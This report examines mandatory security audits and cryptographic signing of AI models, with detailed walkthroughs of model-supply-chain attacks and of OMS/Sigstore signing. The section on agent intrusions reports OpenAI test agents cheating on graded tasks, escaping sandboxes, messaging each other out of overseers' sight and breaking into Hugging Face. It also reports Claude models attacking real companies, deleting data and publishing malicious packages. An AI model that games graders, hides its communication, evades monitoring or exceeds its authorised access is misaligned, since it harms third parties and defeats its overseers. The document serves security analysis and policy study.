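# Mandatory Security Audits and Cryptographic Signing of AI Models as Responses to Cyber Threats

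## The cyber threats behind the rules, and what audits and signatures are

Mandatory security audits and cryptographic signing are two duties that governments have begun to impose, or propose to impose, on companies that build and distribute artificial intelligence. An audit duty requires a developer to let a qualified outsider examine its security and report on it. Illinois has already written one into law. A signing duty requires whoever publishes a model to attach a cryptographic signature that lets any recipient check who vouched for the files and whether anyone has altered them since. Both duties are meant to help against cyber threats that involve AI, but those threats are quite different from one another, and a tool that works against one may do nothing about another.

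An AI model such as GPT or Claude consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that it learned in training. The weights are stored in ordinary files, usually with settings and sometimes with code that loads them. Anyone who has these model files can run or alter the model. Some developers keep the files on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Most people get these from a model hub, a website that hosts models and datasets. In 2026, attackers planted fake models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, and AI agents broke into it.

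### Attacks on models

Attackers sometimes target the model itself. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that open models have a supply-chain problem, because users download powerful models from the internet with little way of knowing what went into them. An attacker can replace a model with malware. A developer can train on poisoned data (examples planted to teach the model unwanted behaviour) or use a vulnerable version of a software framework. Some of this has already happened in real attacks. Attackers can also steal a closed model's weights, which gives them a working copy that the developer cannot monitor.

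In the spring of 2026, someone uploaded a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to Hugging Face, where it stayed up for about 18 hours. Anyone who trusted the name and loaded the model in the usual way also ran a hidden program that stole their browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases and other credentials. The security firm HiddenLayer found six related uploads from a single account, some of which used the names of other popular models, such as DeepSeek's.

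### Attacks by people using models

People can also use a genuine model to attack others. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that hackers had used Claude to run a large campaign of intrusions. It attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese government, though independent intelligence agencies had not publicly confirmed this at the time. The hackers used Claude as customers do and did not need its weights.

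AI has also sped up the discovery of the flaws that such attacks depend on. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVEs) passed 100,000 entries for the year on 13 November 2026. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 that afternoon. A second tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to people searching code with AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed roughly stable.

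The totals have grown partly because the programme that runs the catalogue now lets more organisations issue identifiers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock. More discoveries also do not necessarily mean more attacks. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. Still, 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 vulnerabilities that attackers can use, and defenders have little time to fix them. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

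### Intrusions by AI agents: OpenAI and Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it run commands, write files and browse the web over many steps without a person approving each one. In 2026 several agents broke into organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

The largest case began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The test used an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer, the "flag". OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. But the agents needed to install software packages, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

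OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, soon creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May agents had also found a way to send requests to the internet through Artifactory. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled the later alarms did not learn of its significance. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop. Artifactory went down under the load on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July.

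A day later the agents got back on the internet through another unknown flaw in Artifactory, and they had a new message board where they wrote messages as folder names. They inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them. On 11 July agents uploaded a dataset built so that Hugging Face's servers revealed their own credentials when processing it. A second flaw then let the agents run commands on those servers. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had executed code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

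Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model had attacked it. The company reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, which is important to the argument about signatures. The attack took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Meanwhile, the agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster before a security alert exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

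The agents gained nothing from all this. Most of them already had the flag by cheating, but they had read the public version of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's internal grader didn't check this. Most of the damage came from the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

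OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed cheating that training had reinforced, persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents that took on one another's goals. It also faulted itself for not applying its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It later found that the current version of that monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, argues that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or limited the incident. Both accounts can be right, because stronger sandboxing would probably have contained these agents without removing their tendency to try to escape.

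### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that a review of 141,006 runs had found three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. In August, the company found a fourth case in a batch that the first review had missed, and disclosed it in September. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

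All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither company knew.

- **January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.** The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the abort command did not work. After that it found its way to a third party's machine, took administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's personal information. It tried to give up eight times in all.
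- **Claude Opus 4.7.** In four separate runs the model attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It reached several hundred rows of production data and, in one run, apparently deleted a user's account. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the site was real.
- **An internal research model.** It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it recognised that the system had no connection with the exercise.
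- **Claude Mythos 5.** The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed it in less than an hour. By then 15 real systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" because the models had acted on a false picture of where they were. By September it had replayed the transcripts with the evidence edited and reached a harsher view. It concluded that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real, which it calls biased reasoning, and had pursued the task recklessly. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous proof made it stand down. Opus 4.7 responded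 instead to whether it had permission. A notice on the target system forbidding access cut the rate at which it engaged the real site from about 69% to about 23%.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and because models that called the setting fake were correct this time. The gap between the models is more informative. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, is investigating all four incidents under an agreement with Anthropic. The four do not include a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers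 in that case had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

Officials reacted quickly. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August asking it to preserve its records, Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California followed on 30 September. It also describes a rush of bills, investigations and task forces.

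### Hashes, signatures, evaluations and audits

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of a model's many billions of weights changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to check whether they have the same file. A hash alone does not show who made the file.

To sign a file, a publisher needs a matching pair of long numbers called keys. The publisher guards the secret key and gives the public key to everyone. A digital signature is a value that the publisher computes from the file with the secret key and that anyone can check with the public key. If users had checked the counterfeit Privacy Filter against a public key they knew to be OpenAI's, the check would have failed. Signatures protect users only while the secret key stays secret. On 13 July the agents inside OpenAI's network obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign its login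 credentials and forged administrator credentials with it.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results.

In a security audit, a qualified party checks a developer, model or system against stated security criteria and reports the result. If the criteria required test machines to have no route to the internet, an auditor would try to reach the internet from one. In Irregular's exercises, that attempt would have succeeded. Companies also use the word "audit" more loosely. Anthropic's "pre-release auditing" means evaluations of a model's behaviour that the company runs itself. An audit may be followed by certification, in which a recognised body declares that the thing examined meets a standard. A hospital, for example,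 can then rely on the certificate when buying a system instead of repeating the examination.

Of the three threats, signatures seem suited only to the fake Privacy Filter. They would not have helped against the campaign of November 2025, because the hackers were using the real Claude and any check of its files would have passed. They would also have done little about the agents. The models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, unaltered, and if Mythos 5 had signed its malicious package with a key of its own, the signature would have been valid. Audits seem more useful against the agents, since an open internet connection in Irregular's exercises went unnoticed from January to July and an outsider could have found it in an afternoon. It is less clear how much else an audit would have caught. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in Artifactory that nobody had yet discovered, and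 Anthropic's own testing before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave as it did.

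## How a model is signed and how the signature is checked

A signature would have exposed the counterfeit Privacy Filter only if OpenAI had signed the real model and users had looked for that signature. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), an open format for signing models and checking their signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a publisher signs all of a model's files as one unit.

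A model is rarely a single file. The weights may fill several files of about 20 GB each, and they come with a configuration file and a tokenizer, the table used to split text into the pieces a model reads. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine correctly signed files from different versions into a model that nobody released, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

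### The procedure

The signing program works through a model's folder in five steps:

1. It lists every file by its path, leaving out the housekeeping files of Git, the version-control system that Hugging Face uses.
2. It hashes each file, normally with the SHA-256 function, whose output is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. It can also split a very large file and hash the parts.
3. It writes the paths and hashes into a list, the manifest, in a fixed format.
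4. It signs the manifest with the publisher's secret key.
5. It saves the manifest, the signature and whatever a recipient needs for checking them, such as a certificate, in one small file. The publisher posts this file next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.

The recipient's program starts with the small file and checks that the signature fits the manifest. It then hashes the downloaded files again, and every hash must match the manifest. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the most common signing program, describes this procedure. Sigstore is an open-source project that makes signing tools and runs a free signing service.

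Suppose a publisher signs a model with three files, and an attacker who controls the download site changes one byte of the weights. The hashes below are made up and cut to eight characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4be107c9 | 4be107c9 |
| tokenizer.json | a92f55d0 | a92f55d0 |
| model.safetensors (the weights) | 7c03e81b | d5f61a94 |

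The signature still matches the manifest, which the attacker has not changed. But the third file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so verification fails. The recipient can tell which file changed, but the new hash bears no resemblance to the old one, so it doesn't show where or why.

A more careful attacker would also write d5f61a94 into the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest, and the attacker can't make a new one without the publisher's secret key. The attacker's only remaining option is to sign the altered manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, so the recipient would notice the substitution only by checking whose key produced it.

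Verification also fails if files are missing or extra files are present. When Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its configuration file, the program reported a signature mismatch. NVIDIA uses the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. The program has a setting that allows extra unsigned files, but NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends the strict check for production releases.

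### Whose signature is it?

OMS lets publishers choose how to prove their identity. The simplest option is a bare key pair, which doesn't identify its owner, so recipients have to confirm in some other way that the public key belongs to the publisher. That can work inside one company or between firms that already deal with each other, but it works poorly between strangers on a model hub.

A certificate is a signed statement, issued by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. A company can run a private authority for its own staff and customers or use a public one that outsiders already trust, though states differ on which authorities they accept. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but this proves little more than a key alone does, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage it.

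Both options leave the publisher with a secret key to protect for years. Google (2025) argues that the average developer does not want to do this, and recommends Sigstore's service as the default. With Sigstore, the developer runs the signing command and logs in to a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The login provider issues a token confirming the login. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new public key to the developer's email address, according to the security company Evertrust. The program signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record from which entries are never removed.

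The log's timestamp lets a recipient confirm years later that the signing happened within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The signature can therefore still be verified after the certificate expires, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. A company can also have its automated training system sign under the system's own identity instead of a person's, which leaves fewer chances for someone to alter the model between training and signing.

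The login is the weak point, because Sigstore's *Security model* treats a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof that someone owns an identity. Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature on any model, including a counterfeit. So the recipient has to specify both the identity and the login provider they will accept. The provider matters because a different one might accept weaker evidence that someone owns the same email address. Sigstore's program has default settings for signing but none for verification, since users have to decide whom to trust. For the Granite models, the instructions in IBM's *Signature verification* give a dedicated IBM email address and the address of IBM's own login service.

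*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says recipients should decide whether they trust the signer before they look at the hashes. To do that, they need to know which identity to expect. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the company's certificate from its model catalogue's servers. An attacker who took over those servers could presumably replace the certificate along with the models, so a user who saved the certificate earlier is safer than one who downloads it each time.

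The signer of a model may not be its maker. NVIDIA's catalogue, for example, includes Meta's Llama 3.1 under NVIDIA's signature. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but it is evidence that they match Meta's release only to the extent that the user trusts NVIDIA to have checked.

### Stolen keys and withdrawn certificates

A thief with a publisher's secret key can sign anything, and recipients can't tell the thief's signatures from the publisher's. The publisher then must warn every user to stop trusting the old key, and must sign all of its models again with a new one. With a bare key, users have no standard place to look for such a warning.

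A certificate authority can revoke a certificate by announcing that nobody should trust it any more. This helps only if the recipient's software checks for the announcement. Revocation can also affect legitimate releases, because one certificate may cover years of them as well as the thief's. *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths*, by the security company Chainguard, describes having to revoke everything tied to a signature when nobody can pinpoint the bad file.

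Sigstore's certificates expire so quickly that stealing the keys is of little use. An attacker would target the developer's login account instead, so Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends two-factor login for every account used for signing. If an attacker takes over an account, users can check the log to see exactly which models the attacker signed with it, then reject those and keep the rest.

This works only if someone reads the log, and Sigstore asks signers to watch it for signatures they did not make. A small publisher may well not do so. The log is also permanent, so nobody can remove even an illegitimate entry, according to the summary of a talk at KubeCon (2025), a conference for cloud engineers. A bad signature therefore still passes the mathematical check, and users have to add their own rule to refuse it. Sigstore's own servers are also a target, and its threat model covers the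 compromise of its certificate authority, its logs and the login providers.

### From "unchanged" to "made this way"

The signature described so far covers a list of hashes, but a signature can also cover a statement about how the model was made. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and properties (it got this score on this test). Each claim ends with the identity of whoever makes it. A signed provenance claim is called a provenance attestation.

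An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, including its training datasets, its parent models and the software it depends on. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that CycloneDX, a common format for these documents, is now an international standard, ECMA-424. Anyone could edit an unsigned bill of materials. But the software developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the manifest, the provenance attestation and the bill of materials can all use the same signed format, so one program could check them all.

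The practical benefit of attestations comes after something goes wrong. If a company learns that a public dataset contained poisoned examples, it can search its attestations for models trained on that dataset instead of having to ask every supplier.

CoSAI describes three levels for companies to work towards. At the lowest, a company signs the model's files. At the next, it links each model's signature to those of the models and data it came from, so that a fine-tuned model (one trained further for a special purpose) can be traced to its parent. At the highest, it adds detailed statements that software can check against company policy, for example to reject any model trained on data the company doesn't trust. CoSAI also recommends signing when training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter the model in between.

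OMS is mostly at the lowest level. When Sigstore released version 1.1.1 of the program in October 2025, it still described signed model cards (summaries of a model's data and test results) as planned.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious scheme, a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer the model gives. Sharif submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards but has not endorsed the proposal. The version of 31 March expired on 2 October, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites a revision from August.

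Signing starts with the training data. The developer hashes every document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and signs that last hash. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others, which could be useful in a copyright case or an audit.

The next record covers the weights and includes the hash of the training record. If someone makes a quantized model, a compressed copy with less precise weights, another record links the copy to the original and lists how much the weights in each layer have changed. An unusually large change in one layer might mean that someone tampered with it during compression. A deployment record links a running copy of the model to a new key, which is used to sign each answer together with a hash of the user's prompt. To check an answer,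 a verifier follows the links back to the training data.

Sharif's scheme would also work for customers of closed models, who can't use OMS because they never see the model's files and so have nothing to hash. They would get a signed record of which weights produced their answer, backed by a report from the hardware that ran the model. The scheme would also require managing more keys. The draft calls for developers to replace the keys that sign answers at least monthly. After a theft, users must reject everything signed with the stolen key, including genuine answers from before the theft.

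A signature doesn't guarantee that any of these statements are true. Sharif's sample training record includes declarations that every document was properly licensed and that screening flagged none as poisoned. The signature would prove who made these declarations and when, but a careless or lying developer could sign them just as easily. CoSAI's answer is that users who catch a signer in a false claim will trust that signer less in future. The prospect of losing trust seems a real deterrent for NVIDIA but hardly one for an account opened last week. It also depends on someone catching the false claim, which usually requires someone with access to the developer's records to examine them.

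### What it costs

The signing itself is quick because the program signs only a short list of hashes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured about 9 milliseconds for a list with a single hash. Hashing takes nearly all the time because it requires reading every byte of the model.

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) timed a program that checks a model's hash before loading it. A 1 GiB file took 3.3 seconds, or roughly 310 MiB per second. At that speed, the 131 GB version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would take just under seven minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives similar estimates of several minutes for a 100 GB model and tens of minutes for one near 1 TB.

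Someone who downloads a model once can easily wait a few minutes for the check, but the delay is a bigger problem for a company that loads models all day. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel calculate that checking 10,000 model variants of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours of continuous computation. Such a company will be tempted to check each model once and trust the stored copy from then on, which leaves it exposed to anyone who alters the copy later.

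Both teams speed up the check by moving it from the computer's main processor to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model. A standard hash function reads a file in order. Gan and Ghodsi instead cut the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hash thousands of blocks at once and combine the results in a Merkle tree. Their fastest design was 11 to 269 times faster than the main processor. The largest speedup was on GPT2-XL, which can take up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor.

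However, the 269-fold gain used the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, the usual choice in OMS, the gains on the same chip were smaller, from 1.1 to 30 times across designs and models, because modern main processors have special circuitry that already makes SHA-256 fast. The NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, reached a gain of about 52 times. A Merkle tree also gives a different result from an ordinary hash of the same file, so publisher and recipient would have to agree to use one.

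GPT2-XL was the largest model in these tests, with 1.6 billion weights in about 8.6 GB. Many current models are far bigger, and some do not fit in a single GPU's memory. Spoczynski and Melara deal with this by processing the model in pieces. They describe the gain for a 100 GB model as "minutes to seconds", a much rougher figure than Gan and Ghodsi's benchmarks. Loading the data onto the GPU also takes time. The Intel team gives the speed of that connection as 32 GB per second, so a 1 TB model needs at least half a minute to load, though it would have to be loaded anyway to run.

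### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls the company the first major model hub to do so. Signed models have a badge on their pages. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but labels the feature experimental.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach, prototyped by Google's model hub, Kaggle. The hub signs each model automatically at upload, under the uploader's account, and shows visitors whether the signature is valid. Publishers would not have to do anything, so this approach probably has the best chance of spreading. But it ties a model to the account that uploaded it rather than to whoever trained it. A fake Privacy Filter would also get a valid signature, under the impostor's account, and users would have to notice that the account wasn't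 OpenAI's.

The figures for signing on Hugging Face are old and very low. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories there and found signed changes in 132 of them, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had a repository with signed changes. These were Git signatures, which authenticate individual changes to a repository, and the count predates OMS. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the hub's protections as scans for malware, unsafe file formats and exposed credentials.

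After the July break-in, most users had to take Hugging Face's word that it had found no tampering with public models. If the publishers had signed their models, users could have checked for themselves. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model is true only for models whose makers signed them and for users who verify the signatures.

Few users seem to check signatures routinely. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign models in earnest, but the companies that download and run them still have to check the signatures by hand. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), many deployments sign only the weights or the packaged software, leaving out templates and settings, and signing the whole bundle is rare on open hubs.

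Sigstore has built a tool to automate the check on Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run software across large groups of machines. The tool verifies a model just before the program that uses it starts, and blocks the program from starting if the check fails. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* described the tool at launch as an early version still under rapid development. The tool acts only on programs that an administrator has labelled for checking, and other programs start without the check.

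## What signature checks catch and what they miss

Even if every publisher signed its models and every recipient checked the signatures, some attacks would still succeed, depending mostly on when the attacker acts. The check fails if someone changes a file after the publisher signs it, but if the change comes earlier, the publisher's valid signature covers the altered file. Whether the check catches an impostor depends on whose signatures the recipient has decided to accept.

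| Attack | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file after signing | Fails |
| An impostor uses a look-alike account | Fails only if the recipient requires the real maker's signature |
| An impostor re-registers the maker's old account name | Fails only if the recipient's rule goes beyond the account name |
| The signer's files already contain malicious code | Succeeds |
| A thief signs with a stolen key | Succeeds until recipients stop trusting the key |
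| An attacker takes over the system that builds and signs releases | Succeeds |
| Someone uses a genuine model to attack others | Succeeds, if anyone checks at all |
| A third party converts a signed model to another format | The original signature does not cover the copy |

### Files swapped after signing

Signing works best against attacks that replace a model between upload and loading. *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an example involving Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models. Google's upload software put a developer's model into online storage under a predictable name. VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison* explains that the software checked whether storage with that name existed but not whether it belonged to the developer.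 An attacker who guessed the developer's project ID could create the storage first and replace the model before Vertex AI loaded it. Google has since fixed the flaw.

If the developer had signed the model before uploading it, and Vertex AI had checked the signature while loading the files, the check would have failed. A check on the developer's computer would have succeeded, since the files there were still genuine. The check therefore needs to happen just before the model runs.

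An attacker who replaces a model's files could also delete the signature. Few publishers sign their models, so many recipients presumably accept unsigned ones, and they would accept the replacement too unless they required signatures on models from that publisher. Signatures on old versions remain valid, so an attacker who controls a download site could keep offering a version with a known flaw.

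### Look-alike accounts

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin showed how easy it is to impersonate a model's maker. They downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and used an editing method called ROME to change one fact in it. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face from an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h".

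The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that such edits are hard to detect by testing. But ToxiGen covers toxic language, so it was unlikely to detect a mistake about the moon landing. Huynh and Hardouin also worked for a company that was developing a tool to prove where models come from.

Signing the original model would have exposed the fake only to users who required EleutherAI's signature and had not copied the expected signer identity from the impostor's page.

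The counterfeit Privacy Filter of 2026 was more elaborate. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostor copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program included in the download. The fake topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. These numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated.

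The program fetched the malware through a function named "verify checksum integrity", so anyone who skimmed the code would have seen what looked like a security check. A real check has to run before any of the downloaded code does, using software the user already has.

### Re-registered account names

An impostor can sometimes get the maker's real account name. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by author name and model name, and when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the old name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When they deployed the model through the service, the code gave them remote access to the environment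 running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could claim.

Users are even less likely to notice the problem when a model has changed owners. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner's copy, so programs keep working. But if the old owner deletes its account and an attacker registers that account's name, the redirect stops and the same programs download the attacker's model.

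The attacker's model fails the signature check if the recipient requires the original maker's key, but it could pass if the recipient goes by the account name, which the attacker now owns. The approach that Kaggle prototyped could have this weakness, because the hub signs each model under the uploader's account. A hub could avoid it by never reissuing names, or by tying signatures to a permanent account number.

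After receiving Saraf and Balassiano's report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with deleted authors and blocking their deployment. The researchers also advise developers to specify the exact model version by its commit identifier. This identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents, so an attacker who re-registers a deleted account can't produce a different model with the same identifier. This check works even for unsigned models, but developers must update the identifier by hand for each new version, and it protects them only if the version they first chose was genuine.

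### Malicious files with valid signatures

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recalls that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. If the uploaders had signed these models, every signature would have been valid. A signature would also be valid if a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data and then signed it.

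This problem affects all software, but it is worse for model weights. A programmer can read a program's source code and, with some work, rebuild the program from it to confirm that the two match. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, and repeating the training does not produce exactly the same weights. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a matching hash therefore gives no evidence that the weights came from the training process described in their provenance attestation.

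Signatures could still help after someone discovers an attack. HiddenLayer found the six related uploads by checking which other accounts the Privacy Filter's suspicious supporters followed. If the attacker had signed everything under one identity, investigators could have searched for that identity directly. But attackers who expect such a search will use a new identity each time.

### Stolen keys

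Twice in the spring of 2026, attackers got close to the keys OpenAI uses to sign its apps. On 31 March, an automated system that signed OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular programming library. The system had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not copy the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and planned to revoke the old one on 8 May.

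Three days after that date, attackers compromised TanStack, a group of programming libraries. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and, through them, code repositories that contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with its certificates, but it replaced the certificates again.

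The thieves could have used a working certificate to sign malware as OpenAI. Revoking it quickly would have caused trouble for honest users, because macOS blocks new downloads and first launches of apps signed with a revoked certificate. Both times, OpenAI gave users about a month to update.

OpenAI could wait because new Mac software needs Apple's approval, called notarization, as well as a valid signature. Without that approval, macOS blocks the software by default. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse approval for anything new signed with the old certificates. OMS, the model-signing format, doesn't require a third party to approve each release, so someone who stole a model-signing key could do damage until recipients stopped trusting the key.

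### Compromised build systems

Short-lived certificates like Sigstore's would have left OpenAI with no long-term key to lose. But they shift the risk to the automated system that logs in and signs, and the TanStack attack shows what can happen there. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public store for JavaScript software, in six minutes. They never stole TanStack's npm passwords or tokens. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how they did it:

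1. The day before, an attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. TanStack's automated system ran code from the proposal with more permissions than an outsider should have.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that the system reuses between jobs.
3. When TanStack's maintainers approved unrelated changes, the release job loaded the planted files and ran them.
4. The malware took the job's temporary login token and used it to publish packages as TanStack.

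According to Tenable's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-45321*, the attackers did not alter the publishing procedure. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported that the malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations. Anyone checking their origin would have correctly found that they came from TanStack's own release system. StepSecurity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance identifies the system that built a package but can't show whether that system was working as it should.

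The attestations used SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that grades how well a build system protects its output. Kurmi put the packages at Level 3, which requires the system to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials. But the SLSA project (2026) says the attackers exploited the lack of these protections, which Level 2 does not require. So a valid attestation may not be good evidence that a build system meets the level claimed for it.

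The malware was a worm that spread by stealing credentials from infected machines and republishing other packages their owners maintained. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) reports that packages from later victims, including the AI company Mistral AI, also carried provenance that looked valid. SLSA recommends that users specify which build system they expect for each package instead of accepting any valid attestation. This might have stopped some of the later packages, if the worm built them outside their owners' usual systems, but it would not have stopped the original 84, which came from the expected build system.

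Provenance checks are more useful against simple theft of publishing credentials. *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post on the blog AutoDoc Security Notes, says that the Axios attackers published by hand with a stolen token, so their versions lacked the provenance of genuine releases. A user who required provenance would have rejected them.

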